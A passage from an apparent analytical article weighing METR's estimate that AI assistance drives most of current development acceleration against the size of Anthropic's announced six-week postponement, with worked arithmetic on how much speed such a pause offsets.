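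The finding also suggests that safety work speeds developers up much less than help from AI can. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. In the worked example, the best possible amount of safety work made a developer 15 per cent faster. A developer whose models can help double its speed has much more to gain from using them freely than from avoiding occasional stoppages, which makes a promise to restrict their use harder to keep.

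In its October prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, Anthropic offered to pace its models only if the rest of the industry did the same. The postponement announced on 30 November went further, because no rival had to match it, but it was small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic now works at twice its 2025 speed and loses six weeks in a year, it still makes about 1.8 times as much progress as it would in a year at the old speed. It would have to stop for half of every year to return to that speed. If it works at 1.4 times the old speed, the figure is about 1.2. Six weeks would cancel the acceleration only near the bottom of METR's range.
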